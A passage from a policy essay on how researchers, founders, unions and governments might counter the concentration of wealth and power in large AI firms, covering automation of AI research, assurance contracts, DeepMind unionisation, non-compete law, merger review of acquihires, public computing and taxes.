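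Insiders may not need such large gains to live well. In the interview with Patel, Trammell argued that if machines became productive enough to automate most work, either interest rates would be very high or machine-made goods would become very cheap, so even small savings would buy a lot. At 30% interest, $10,000 would grow to about $1.9 million in 20 years. A nurse with a modest pension fund might then be safe from poverty without having worked at an AI company. But Trammell and Patel also report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth and that 42% own no shares. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorest 50%, and Trammell and Patel expect it to gain little from automation.

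Catching up with the very rich would be much harder, even for insiders. If everyone earned 30% a year, the ratio between a billionaire's fortune and that of a researcher with $5 million would never change. If the billionaire could get 35% through private investments, the ratio would double in about 18 years. Trammell and Patel therefore advise people who want a large share of the future economy to start early, get into private AI companies and take unusual risks: "you will probably go bust, but it is your only hope of catching up."

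If the extreme version of the argument is right, an ordinary job at a large AI firm does not secure a place at the top. A researcher with $5 million is far closer in wealth to the nurse than to the largest shareholders. If the milder version is right, her job gives her a very comfortable life, but she has less reason to think it is her last chance at one.

### What happens when AI does the research

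Drago and Laine note in *The Intelligence Curse* that firms have to treat talented people well, who could otherwise leave for a competitor or start one. This protection would disappear if AI could do their research.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to help rate it, and nobody outside the company has fully checked the figure. The figure also does not measure how much faster the research went. If Claude had done 26% of the work instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, the research would have taken 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times.

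Company insiders can misjudge how much AI tools speed up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to want outside measurements.

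Partial automation can give the remaining staff more power, for example when AI can do part of a project's ten months of work almost instantly.

| Share of the work AI does | Length of the project | Length if staff stop work for a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 11 months |
| 50% | 5 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 1 month | 2 months |
| All | Almost no time | Almost no time |

A month-long strike makes the project a tenth longer when people do all the work, but twice as long when they do only a tenth of it. Imas made a related point to Patel about ordinary jobs. If AI takes over nine of a worker's ten tasks, she can focus on the last one and may become more productive and more in demand. But the company may need far fewer people for that task. If it needs ten instead of 100, the other 90 have already lost their power, and the company can afford to pay the ten almost anything to stay.

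The situation in the last row could arrive soon after the one in the third if AI that improves research also speeds up its own improvement. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each one doubles the speed of research. If each new improvement requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months, the third takes 6.75, and even an endless series of improvements would take only four years in total. If each requires three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows down despite the automation. Shortages of computing power for experiments could slow progress further.

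The first case would also favour the leading company, which would reach each improvement first and could use it to reach the next. Drago and Laine expect slower, more gradual progress, held back by robotics and by tasks with little training data, so they think several companies or countries will remain powerful. *AI 2027*, by contrast, described an explosion of automated research in 2027.

Forecasts vary widely. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a roughly 60% chance that AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that spring, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrived this century. The two forecasts are compatible because the survey defined AGI as AI that does almost all desk jobs better than most professionals, and a company could automate its own research long before that.

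A short timeline makes taking a job at a large firm more urgent but less protective. If the outcome Clark considers more likely happens, a researcher who joins in January 2027 with shares that vest evenly over four years will have received only half of them when the company stops needing her work. She would also have less than two years to change the company from inside. If research still needs people in 2050, she will have many years to bargain, but so will someone who first finishes a doctorate or starts a company.

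### How to tell whether bargaining power is falling

Pay alone would be a poor guide to whether researchers are becoming easier to replace. A company might pay its last few essential researchers more than ever while the rest became unnecessary, and pay could fall simply because share prices fell. Comparing what happens when similar groups leave would be more informative. If one group's departure delayed new models in 2026, but an equally senior group's departure caused no delay in 2028, AI or remaining colleagues would have made such researchers easier to replace. Testing this would require dates from inside the company, because companies often keep delays secret.

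Another sign that staff were losing bargaining power would be that large AI firms stopped making expensive counteroffers to people who threatened to leave, even while revenue and spending on computing kept growing. If only one firm stopped, its staff might just have become less attractive to competitors. If all of them stopped and also rejected staff demands they would once have accepted, falling bargaining power would be the most likely explanation.

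The labour share is less useful for this purpose. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) proposes a decline in it as a sign that companies are adopting AI agents, but *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) shows that wages can rise while the labour share falls. If output doubles from 100 to 200 and workers' share drops from 60% to 40%, their total pay rises from 60 to 80, so they are better off even though a smaller share of the economy depends on their consent.

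## What workers and founders could do together

Whether researchers could agree to leave or avoid a large AI firm together depends on their incentives. In a coordination game, they mainly need reassurance that others will act too, while in a prisoner's dilemma they also need a way to enforce the agreement. If the harm falls on the public rather than on the researchers, the researchers would have to make a sacrifice, or the public would need some bargaining power.

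### A pledge to leave together

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds its signers only if enough others sign. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use the same idea when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

In the earlier example, a large firm pays 100 researchers 8 each. A rival lab can pay its recruits 12 each if at least 30 come, but it fails and pays them nothing if fewer do. An assurance contract could work like this:

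1. The rival makes all 100 researchers a firm offer.
2. Anyone who wants to go signs a pledge to resign on a set date if at least 30 people sign before the deadline.
3. A lawyer collects the signatures and keeps them secret.
4. If fewer than 30 people sign, the lawyer destroys the list and everyone stays. If 30 or more sign, they all resign together.

A signer gets 12 if the pledge succeeds and keeps her 8 if it fails, so she no longer risks ending up with nothing. Without a pledge, she needed to be two-thirds sure that enough colleagues would follow before she moved.

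The pledge could still fail. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) points out that people who expect nobody else to sign have no reason to sign either, especially if signing could harm them. A researcher might worry that her employer will find out. If she counts that risk as a loss of 0.5 and stands to gain 4 from the pledge's success, she should sign only if she thinks it has more than a one in eight chance of succeeding, which is much easier to believe than two in three.

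Courts generally won't force anyone to work for a particular employer, so the pledge cannot fully bind its signers. In this example that hardly matters, because once the rival has its 30 people, anyone who went back would lose 4. The organisers might still wait for 35 signatures in case a few people change their minds.

The law restricts how people leave an employer more than whether they leave. A manager who recruits her own team for a competitor while still employed may breach her duties to her employer, and British courts sometimes delay such moves. Departing employees may not take code or other trade secrets with them.

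The founders of Fairchild Semiconductor left Shockley's laboratory together without a formal contract of this kind. Seven of them first looked for a company that would hire them as a group, and Robert Noyce, whom they wanted as their leader, joined last. An investment banker persuaded them to start a company instead. Their backer, Fairchild Camera and Instrument, had an option to buy them out and used it about two years later. People can therefore leave together successfully and still end up working for somebody else's company.

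AI researchers have also left in groups to found Anthropic and Thinking Machines, though Thinking Machines soon lost some of its leaders to Meta and OpenAI. In the example, nobody who left would want to go back, but a real large firm can raise its offer after people leave. None of the staff campaigns at Google and OpenAI described earlier, including the 2023 letter from OpenAI's employees, used a binding threshold.

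### A pledge to stay out

Tabarrok uses the example of a town that needs a dike to stop a flood to explain the harder problem. If everyone helps build it, each resident gets 900, but someone who stays home while the others build it gets 950. Anyone who works on a dike that never gets high enough loses 100. The mayor could promise to start only if enough workers turn up, so that nobody wastes their effort, but each resident would still prefer to let the others do the work. If the mayor instead promises to build only if everyone agrees to help, a resident who refuses gets 0 instead of 900.

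The same rule could help the 100 researchers in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where each person who joins a large firm gains 10 but lowers every researcher's payoff by 0.3. Suppose they are offered a pledge to stay out that binds only if all 100 sign. If everyone signs, each ends up with 0. If anyone refuses, the pledge lapses, everyone joins and each ends up with −20, so nobody can benefit by refusing to sign while the others stay out.

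A lower threshold brings back the temptation to free ride. The table shows one researcher's results if the pledge needs only 67 signatures and everyone free to join does.

| Other researchers who sign | Result if she signs | Result if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | −20 | −20 |
| 66 | −9.9 | −20 |
| 67 | −9.6 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0 | 9.7 |

She should sign if exactly 66 others do. If 67 or more others sign, she does 9.7 better by joining while they stay out. The pledge could still succeed with exactly 67 signatures, but everyone would rather be one of the 33 who don't sign.

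Requiring all 100 signatures also has problems. If each researcher independently has a 99% chance of signing, the chance that all 100 sign is only about 37%. The last person to sign could demand a large payment, since her signature is worth 20 to each of the other 99. A large firm could also defeat the pledge by paying one researcher slightly more than 20 to refuse, or it could ignore the pledge and hire people from outside the group.

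The signers would also need enforcement, because anyone who joined a large firm after the pledge took effect would gain 9.7. Each signer could put down a deposit worth more than that and lose it if she joined. But if a job at a large firm were worth $1 million more than the alternatives, the deposit would have to be about $1 million, which few new graduates have. In California, the law that voids non-compete agreements, which helps researchers leave large firms, would probably void such a contract too. The pledge would therefore have to rely mostly on conscience and reputation, which work best in a small group whose members know each other.

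### Paying people if a pledge fails

Tabarrok's solution to pessimism is to pay the signers if too few people sign. He called this a dominant assurance contract, and now also calls the payment a refund bonus. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) describes someone who can contribute $80 towards a public good worth $100 to him. If enough others contribute, he gains $20. If they don't, he gets his money back with a bonus.

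The rival lab's investors could promise to pay 1 to each person who signs if fewer than 30 do. A researcher who signs would then get 9 if the pledge fails, compared with 8 if she doesn't sign, and 12 if it succeeds. Signing is therefore her better choice either way, as long as people who come later get worse terms. The investors pay nothing if everyone follows this reasoning, but they pay 29 if the pledge falls one signature short.

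The bonus is less effective when people can benefit without signing. In the pledge to stay out, it makes signing everyone's best choice only if all 100 signatures are required. With a threshold of 67, someone who expects the pledge to fail does better by signing to collect the bonus, but someone who expects 67 others to sign does better by refusing.

Tabarrok's basic model also assumes that everyone values the public good equally and that the organiser knows how much. In one version with many people, whose valuations differed and were private, the organiser's most profitable contract succeeded only about half the time. The LessWrong post *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts can't raise much money when it is hard to find many people who value the good highly enough. A rival lab would have a similar problem, since researchers may hide how much they want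 to leave. The bonus might also attract people who don't intend to join. If their signatures took the contract past its threshold, the rival would open without enough staff.

Experiments with refund bonuses have been encouraging so far. In a laboratory test by Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas, *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, people offered money for a shared project. If the offers fell short of the target, each person got a refund and a bonus proportional to their offer. People responded to the bonuses roughly as theory predicted, though with systematic deviations. *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) found that paying bonuses only to early contributors worked as well as offering them to everyone. In a summary of this research for a talk, Cason and colleagues reported that designs that encouraged early contributions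 nearly doubled the success rate at very low cost.

A bonus could also show that the rival is serious. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) argue in *Signaling Quality* that organisers with strong projects are more willing to offer bonuses because they are less likely to have to pay them, and an experiment supported this. But the participants in all these studies were funding projects, and few can have had as much at stake as a researcher deciding whether to leave her job.

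### Unions at AI firms

A union can bargain for people who want to stay in their jobs. An employer that recognises one has to negotiate with it, so staff don't have to threaten to resign whenever they want something. But in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) reports that only 3.7% of American workers in computer and mathematical jobs are in a union, compared with 10% in other industries. She attributes this partly to high pay and stock options.

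The most prominent campaign is at Google DeepMind in London. In May 2026, Communication Workers Union (CWU) members there voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) does not give the number of members, and Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) notes that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted, so the result reveals little about support among the 1,000 or so people the union hoped to represent.

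DeepMind refused to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's workplace conciliation service. On 12 November, the CWU and another union, Unite, asked a government body to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). In early December, Steinhorn expected about 1,200 employees to vote soon. The unions need more votes for recognition than against it.

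Recent union votes elsewhere in technology have had mixed results. British staff at Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto, voted 75.3% to 24.7% against a union in November, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Engadget's *The Internet Archive's workers are unionizing* reports that staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, voted 158 to 14 in favor of one.

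Other unions at Google have members but little formal power. The Alphabet Workers Union represents more than 1,000 people at Google's parent company. Its first members with bargaining rights were Google Fiber workers in Kansas City, employed by a contractor, who voted 9 to 1 for the union in 2022, according to Fortune (2022). In November 2026, Google let another union, Prospect, recruit among about 7,000 British employees. The agreement gives Prospect no right to bargain for them. It also excludes DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*.

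Even if the DeepMind unions win their ballot, they may not be able to bargain over what matters most to their members. The organisers want the company to stop supplying the American and Israeli militaries, restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind argues that the law limits negotiations to subjects such as holiday pay and hours. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) also reports that British law limits unions' influence to matters such as working conditions. The right to refuse a project might count as a working condition more easily than an end to military contracts would.

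Staff may have other ways to apply pressure. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that some are considering "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to improve products such as Gemini. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that top researchers are so hard to replace that a company would negotiate with them even if the law didn't require it.

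Astral Codex Ten also suggests that staff at competing companies could coordinate. If OpenAI wanted to build a harder-to-monitor model for fear that Anthropic might do so first, employees at both companies could refuse to work on it. The companies might break competition law if they agreed to this themselves, but unions would probably face less scrutiny, according to the essay. However, American unions can lose their legal protection if they help companies restrain trade, so staff could not simply act on their employers' behalf.

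Employees who want to coordinate across companies would also have to avoid revealing confidential information. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly sharing such information with an outside safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, while critics suspected it of punishing whistleblowers.

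Individuals sometimes win concessions without a union. In October 2026, two researchers who had resigned from DeepMind revealed that their contracts banned them for life from criticising the company. Google then told staff it would not enforce the ban against people who left, and removed it from new contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

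### Whether well-paid staff would bargain for outsiders

Some employees are willing to campaign on behalf of other people. DeepMind's organisers worry mainly about the people whom armies might harm with the company's technology. Engadget's *Employees call out Google over AI Search in schools* reports that in November, more than 500 Google employees signed a petition against a plan to cut schools off from Google Search if the schools turned off its AI tools. Google acknowledged the petition but did not respond to its specific demands, according to Mother Jones' *Google workers tell their employer not to punish schools* (2026).

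These demands would cost a typical employee very little. Suppose a researcher owns $5 million of shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion. If her union persuaded the company to give up a contract that added $1 billion to its value, she would lose about $3,300. But if the union made the company share its best technology with smaller rivals, and this cut the company's value by a fifth, she would lose $1 million. She might readily vote for the first demand and against the second, even though the second would reduce the company's power far more.

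Unions in other industries are also divided when their members' jobs are at stake. Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* reports that unions of nurses, professors and flight attendants support a proposed US pause on building data centres, but the electricians' union opposes such bans because its members want the work.

A union that only won higher pay could strengthen a large AI firm's position, because researchers would be less willing to leave for a rival. A union is more likely to reduce concentration if it bargains for terms that make leaving easier, such as faster vesting, shorter notice periods and the right to criticise the company.

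### Bargaining over information

People outside the large AI firms could also bargain together over the information the firms need for their AI systems. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose this for journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. Information is cheap to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Most of its value then goes to whoever can gather and process the most of it, and people have less reason to produce more.

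Under the proposal, producers would let an organisation they trust negotiate for them. It could ask AI firms for payment, limits on how they use the producers' information, and reports on that use. Its members would also try to stop AI firms from obtaining the information without permission.

The group would have to be large enough that an AI firm couldn't get what it needs from other sellers. Suppose the firm needs any six of ten similar newspaper archives. If the newspapers compete, four will sell nothing, so they have reason to undercut each other until the price is close to zero. If five agree to sell only as a group, the firm can get just five archives elsewhere and has to negotiate with the group. But if the firm can do without newspapers altogether, perhaps by training on text written by AI, the group has no power.

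A deal might also make concentration worse. A fixed fee that a large AI firm could easily afford could bankrupt a smaller one, so the group would need to charge small developers less. Independent businesses that agree on prices may also be breaking competition law. Vincent and colleagues want governments to clarify or expand what such groups may legally do.

The paper argues for a policy but does not test it. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America won limits on film studios' use of AI, which shows that creative workers can bargain successfully over AI. But the writers had to strike for nearly five months, and studios depended on them more directly than an AI firm depends on any one newspaper.

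### Promises that founders can keep

A founder who promises never to sell to a large AI firm may change her mind when one makes an offer. She can make the promise more credible by giving someone else a veto. For example, the company can create a golden share, which lets its holder block any sale, and give it to a foundation that would gain nothing from a sale.

Investors may refuse to fund a startup that promises not to sell to a large AI firm, or may ask for a larger stake, because the promise lowers what they can expect from a sale. Suppose a startup has a 60% chance of attracting buyers, and a large AI firm would pay $40 million while the best other buyer would pay $25 million. Ruling out the large firm then costs the founders and investors an average of $9 million.

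Ownership rules can stop a takeover. The founder of the chocolate maker Hershey left control of the company to a trust that supports a school. In 2016, when the food company Mondelez offered about $23 billion for Hershey, the trust held roughly four fifths of the votes. Hershey rejected the offer, and Mondelez gave up. But this protection depends on the people who control the votes. The trust itself had tried to sell the company in 2002 and stopped only after local protests and a legal challenge.

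DeepMind's founders had less protection when they sold their company to Google in 2014. Google reportedly promised them that it would not use their technology for military purposes and would set up an ethics board. The founders later spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. Nolan reports that in April 2026, Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The founders had given up the ownership that might have let them enforce the original promises.

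A veto over the sale of a company would not stop a hire-and-license deal like Google's with Character.AI. Founders could extend the veto to licences for their main technology, and have their own shares vest slowly so that they would forfeit some by leaving early. They usually couldn't bind themselves never to work for a large AI firm, because California would probably refuse to enforce that too.

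Founders should also be careful about making such promises together. One founder can decide not to sell to Google, but if 20 competing startups agree not to, they may be organising an illegal boycott. Blocking a takeover also does not always spread power more widely. Anthropic's founders and its trust have enough votes to stop one, but Anthropic is already one of the largest AI firms.

### Who would have to go first

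All these remedies depend on someone acting first. The results suggested in the last column of the table would be hard to achieve without weakening the large AI firms or giving someone else more power.

| Remedy | Who acts first | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge to leave together | A rival lab with money and firm offers | Most signers still work there after two years, and no large AI firm owns it |
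| Pledge to stay out | An organiser whom everyone in a small group trusts | The large AI firms hire fewer people in that field, not just different ones |
| Refund bonus | A funder who can afford to lose the bonuses | More pledges reach their threshold than similar pledges without bonuses |
| Union | Employees willing to be known as organisers | A written agreement stops the firm from doing something profitable |
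| Bargaining over information | Owners of information that is hard to replace | Large AI firms accept limits or pay, and small developers can still afford access |
| Veto over a sale | Founders, before they take much outside money | The startup turns down a high offer and keeps competing |

Some DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union before the company can claim that automation has made them replaceable. A founder's veto rests on legal ownership, so it could outlast remedies that depend on staff, as long as courts still enforce it.

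## What law and public money could change

Pledges and unions require people to organise, but a government can change the choice each researcher or founder faces without waiting for them to coordinate. It can make large AI firms easier to leave, make it harder for those firms to absorb startups, fund alternatives, or tax the rewards of working for them. The main objection is that some of these measures would also give more people and organisations access to powerful AI.

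### Non-compete agreements

A non-compete agreement forbids someone who leaves a job from working for a competitor for a set time. How much it deters a researcher depends on how long it lasts and whether anyone pays her while she waits.

In the earlier example, a researcher earning 8 a year at a large firm had to be two-thirds sure that a rival lab would succeed before she moved there for 12 a year. Suppose she plans three years ahead, so she would earn 24 by staying. A one-year unpaid non-compete would leave her only two years at the rival, where she could earn the same total, so she would gain nothing by moving even if success were certain. With a three-month unpaid non-compete, she would need to be about 73% sure. If the large firm paid her 8 for a full year of waiting, she would again need to be only two-thirds sure, but the rival would have to survive that year without her.

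Google DeepMind reportedly uses paid noncompetes in Britain. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025), some senior researchers who resign spend a year on paid leave before they can join a competitor. Open-weight models trail the leading models by months, so a competitor may have learned much of what such a researcher knows by the time she arrives.

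California has refused to enforce almost all non-competes since 1872, except for people who sell a business. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, so many of their researchers can already join a rival as soon as they resign. These firms still grew very large. Extending California's rule elsewhere would therefore help fewer AI researchers than one might expect and would not by itself keep the industry open.

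The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, tried to apply a similar rule nationwide in April 2024. Its ban would have cancelled about 30 million existing contracts (Ferguson 2025, *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*). A federal court in Texas set the rule aside that August, ruling that the FTC had no power to make it. Andrew Ferguson had voted against the rule for the same reason, and after he became chairman, the FTC voted 3–1 in September 2025 to drop its appeals.

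The FTC now challenges non-competes one case at a time. National Law Review's *Noncompete Agreements in 2026* (2026) found little activity beyond a case against a pet cremation company and some warning letters. The Workforce Mobility Act, a bill in Congress, would ban most non-competes. Senators reintroduced it in June 2025, and two House members did so in September 2026 (Office of Congressman Scott Peters, *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity*, 2026). National Law Review thought the bill had a slim chance of passing.

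That leaves noncompetes to the states, which have moved in opposite directions. The American rows in the table below draw on National Law Review's *The Noncompete Map is Splintering*.

| Place | Law on non-competes at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| California, Minnesota, North Dakota, Oklahoma | Generally void |
| Washington | Void from 30 June 2027, including those already signed |
| Illinois | Allowed for people earning over $75,000, rising to $80,000 in January 2027 |
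| Florida | Up to four years for some well-paid employees, with courts required to enforce them at first |
| United Kingdom | No fixed limit on length or pay, though courts reject unreasonable terms |

Washington State's law matters most for AI because Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters there. It also covers contracts that make people give up pay or benefits if they take another job. It probably does not cover ordinary share vesting, because an employee who leaves loses the same unvested shares whether she joins a competitor or retires. An employee with $3 million in unvested shares would therefore still have a strong reason to stay.

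Britain may be next to change its law. In October 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation after technology founders complained that non-competes, long notice periods and enforced leave made hiring difficult (Mondaq, *Government Announces Plans To Limit Non-competes In New Legislation*). He also objected to people being "held back and unpaid" while they wait (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes*, 2026). The government plans to publish details in early 2027 (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *No Further Details Of Non-compete Reform Proposals Included In Budget*, 2026).

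Many proposals to restrict non-compete clauses would miss AI researchers because they protect only lower-paid workers. Australia plans to ban the clauses for workers who earn less than a high income threshold. In its response to *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) favours a ban below a salary threshold and a time limit above it. The CMA thinks well-paid staff can negotiate better and more easily afford a few months without work. The time limit would matter much more than the ban to a researcher at DeepMind. An earlier British government proposed a limit of three months, but DeepMind could respond with a longer notice period unless the law limited that too.

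### Evidence on pay and new firms

Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2023), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, tracked changes in every American state's non-compete law from 1991 to 2014. About nine in ten changes came from court rulings, which are less likely than new legislation to reflect the local economy because judges have to follow precedent. When a state moved from the 25th to the 75th percentile of enforcement strictness, average earnings fell by about 2%. Johnson and colleagues estimate that ending enforcement everywhere would raise average earnings by 3.5% to 13.7%, though no state changed its law by enough to test this directly.

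Researchers have found that stricter enforcement of non-competes in one state lowered earnings just across the border, where the law had not changed. The person who signs a non-compete may get something in return, but other workers lose because employers in the area make fewer job offers. This weakens the argument that governments should leave such contracts to the people who sign them.

They also found that in states that weakly enforced non-competes, workers' pay reflected the best job market since they had started their current job, because they could use outside offers to ask for more. In states with strict enforcement, pay depended mainly on conditions when workers were hired. An AI researcher who signed a strict non-compete in 2021 might therefore have gained much less from the later competition for her skills.

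Estimates for technology workers are similar in size. If California enforced non-competes as strictly as Florida, they would earn 2.5% to 3.5% less and stay in each job about 7.5% longer, according to University of Michigan News' *Locked in*. But the evidence for the best-paid people is mixed. Johnson and colleagues cite one study in which stricter enforcement lowered executives' pay and another in which it raised their pay. Doctors earn more in states with strict enforcement.

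*The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jeffers, 2024) used LinkedIn data and found that when states enforced non-competes more strictly, fewer people left jobs that depended on specialised knowledge, and fewer new firms started in the affected industries. Established firms that relied on such workers invested more in buildings and equipment. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) found that strict enforcement increased research spending but reduced the number of patents, apparently because inventors moved less and shared less of what they knew.

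Limits on non-competes have better evidence than any other measure here. They make it easier for people to leave, and probably increase the number of new firms. But the evidence comes from ordinary industries before 2015, and a new AI company needs far more money than most of the firms studied. When changing jobs is easy but starting a competitor is expensive, people may move between large firms instead, as most people who recently left DeepMind have done.

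A ban on non-competes also makes it easier for a large firm to hire a startup's staff. Most of the AI startups that lost their leaders to large firms were in California, which bans most non-competes.

### Merger control and hiring deals

Merger law was designed for companies that buy other companies. In the United States, a buyer must notify the government before purchasing shares or assets worth more than about $130 million, with some exceptions. Hiring people is not a purchase of assets, and neither, usually, is a licence that leaves the startup free to license its technology to others. Non-voting shares are also exempt from notification, and press reports described Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI as non-voting. The government can challenge a deal that nobody had to report, but it must first show that the deal amounts to an acquisition.

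Britain's merger law is broader. It applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and an enterprise can be part of a business. In September 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had acquired an enterprise when it hired most of Inflection's team and licensed its technology. The CMA could therefore review the deal. It approved the deal because few people in Britain used Inflection's chatbot and it did not think Inflection's models put much competitive pressure on Microsoft.

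Other European authorities agreed that the deal was a merger but could not review it. Inflection's sales were too small for the European Commission's usual rules. Seven countries asked the Commission to take the case anyway but withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled against that kind of referral. Germany can review deals based on their price instead of the target's sales, which should help it review purchases of young companies. But Germany's competition authority found that Inflection had no substantial business there.

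In 2024, the US FTC looked into two such deals, Microsoft's with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept, according to press reports. In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured its agreement with Character.AI to avoid a merger review. In January 2026, Ferguson said the FTC would take a closer look at acquihires. None of these inquiries had led to a public challenge by then.

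The Inflection case shows that wider powers alone might not change much. A startup with few customers so far might later become a strong competitor, but its small market share makes losing it appear to do little harm. Suppose a startup has a 5% chance of becoming a strong competitor, and that this would be worth $10 billion to customers. Losing it costs them $500 million on average, but an authority that judges by the most likely outcome will approve every such deal.

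Authorities could ask large AI firms to show that a deal would not remove a possible competitor. They could also require notice whenever one of these firms pays a startup and hires more than, say, a quarter of its technical staff within a year. A firm could avoid giving notice by staying just below that limit, but it would have to leave more of the team at the startup.

Even then, an authority can cancel a licence or order a firm to sell shares, but it can't order researchers back to their old jobs. Blocking an acquihire therefore saves the startup only if its staff want to stay enough to turn down higher pay elsewhere. In the earlier example, the engineer would stay if an authority blocked the sale, because her enjoyment of the work at the startup, worth 4 to her, lets it keep her for less than the large firm would pay. If that enjoyment were worth only 1, the large firm could outbid the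 startup for her, and the startup's investors would get nothing.

Tighter review could also discourage investors who count on selling startups, which might leave fewer lasting competitors. Hardly anyone has tried to block a hire-and-license deal, so there is no direct evidence that doing so would work. Requiring firms to give notice of these deals seems easier to justify, because it would at least show how common they are.

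### Public computing, grants and open models

Researchers who want to study the most advanced AI often have to join a company to get enough computing power. The share of new American AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls on the US government to fund two programmes that would give people outside these companies access to computing power. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) would serve researchers and small businesses in many fields, and an Energy Department programme would support scientific and national security work. Neither had full funding when the paper was written.

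Public programmes have tiny budgets compared with those of the large firms. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend about $2 billion a day on capital projects in 2026.

| Programme | Sum | Time the four firms take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, as an official task force proposed it in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | 31 hours |
| European fund for very large AI data centres, announced in 2025 | €20 billion | Less than two weeks |
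| Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer | £225 million | About 4 hours |
| US grant and Nvidia support for open models at the Allen Institute for AI | $152 million over five years | Less than 2 hours |

The comparison makes the public programmes look weaker than they are, because most of the companies' data centres serve customers. But no plausible research budget would let a university train the most advanced model every year. Supporters of public programmes mostly accept this limit. Taufer and colleagues think the government should not try to compete with industry. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, proposes a shared research organisation for universities, companies and the public, and concedes that it would never match the largest laboratories' budgets. He hopes that less computing power would push its researchers towards new designs and safety methods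 that the large firms overlook.

A smaller programme could still change some people's decisions. A university with enough computers of its own might keep a researcher who would join Anthropic only for its computers, but it would not keep one who wants Anthropic's shares. Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers are in each group. Governments could find out by comparing how many graduates of universities that narrowly won a large computing grant joined large AI firms over the next few years with how many did so from universities that narrowly missed one.

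Public funding also has to continue. Taufer and colleagues warn against buying chips only once, because the equipment soon becomes obsolete and users need trained support staff. A researcher deciding whether to spend five years at a public laboratory would reasonably ask whether it will have working computers for all five.

Public money might achieve more as insurance. In the example of the rival lab, the option of returning to the large firm for 5 was enough to make all 100 researchers move. A government could have the same effect by promising each recruit 5 if the lab failed, perhaps as a research fellowship. It would pay nothing if all 100 moved, because the lab would succeed, but 145 if only 29 moved and the lab failed. No government appears to have tried this, and it would work badly if it encouraged people to start labs without a realistic plan.

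Governments can also support open-weight models, which help founders who don't want to depend on a large firm. Swiss public universities released one, Apertus, in 2025, along with its training data and methods. It was far less capable than the leading models, so it was more useful for research than as a replacement for them. The open-weight models that compete for customers come mainly from Chinese companies. A government that wanted founders to keep this option would have to pay for much more capable models or persuade companies to keep releasing theirs, for example by buying services that run on open-weight models.

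### Taxes and public ownership

Taxing AI fortunes would make a job at a large AI firm less rewarding, but it might not stop many people from taking one. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a researcher gains 10 by joining and loses 0.3 as a result of her own decision. A 50% tax on the gain would leave her 5, so she would still join. The tax would have to exceed 97% to make staying out better for her.

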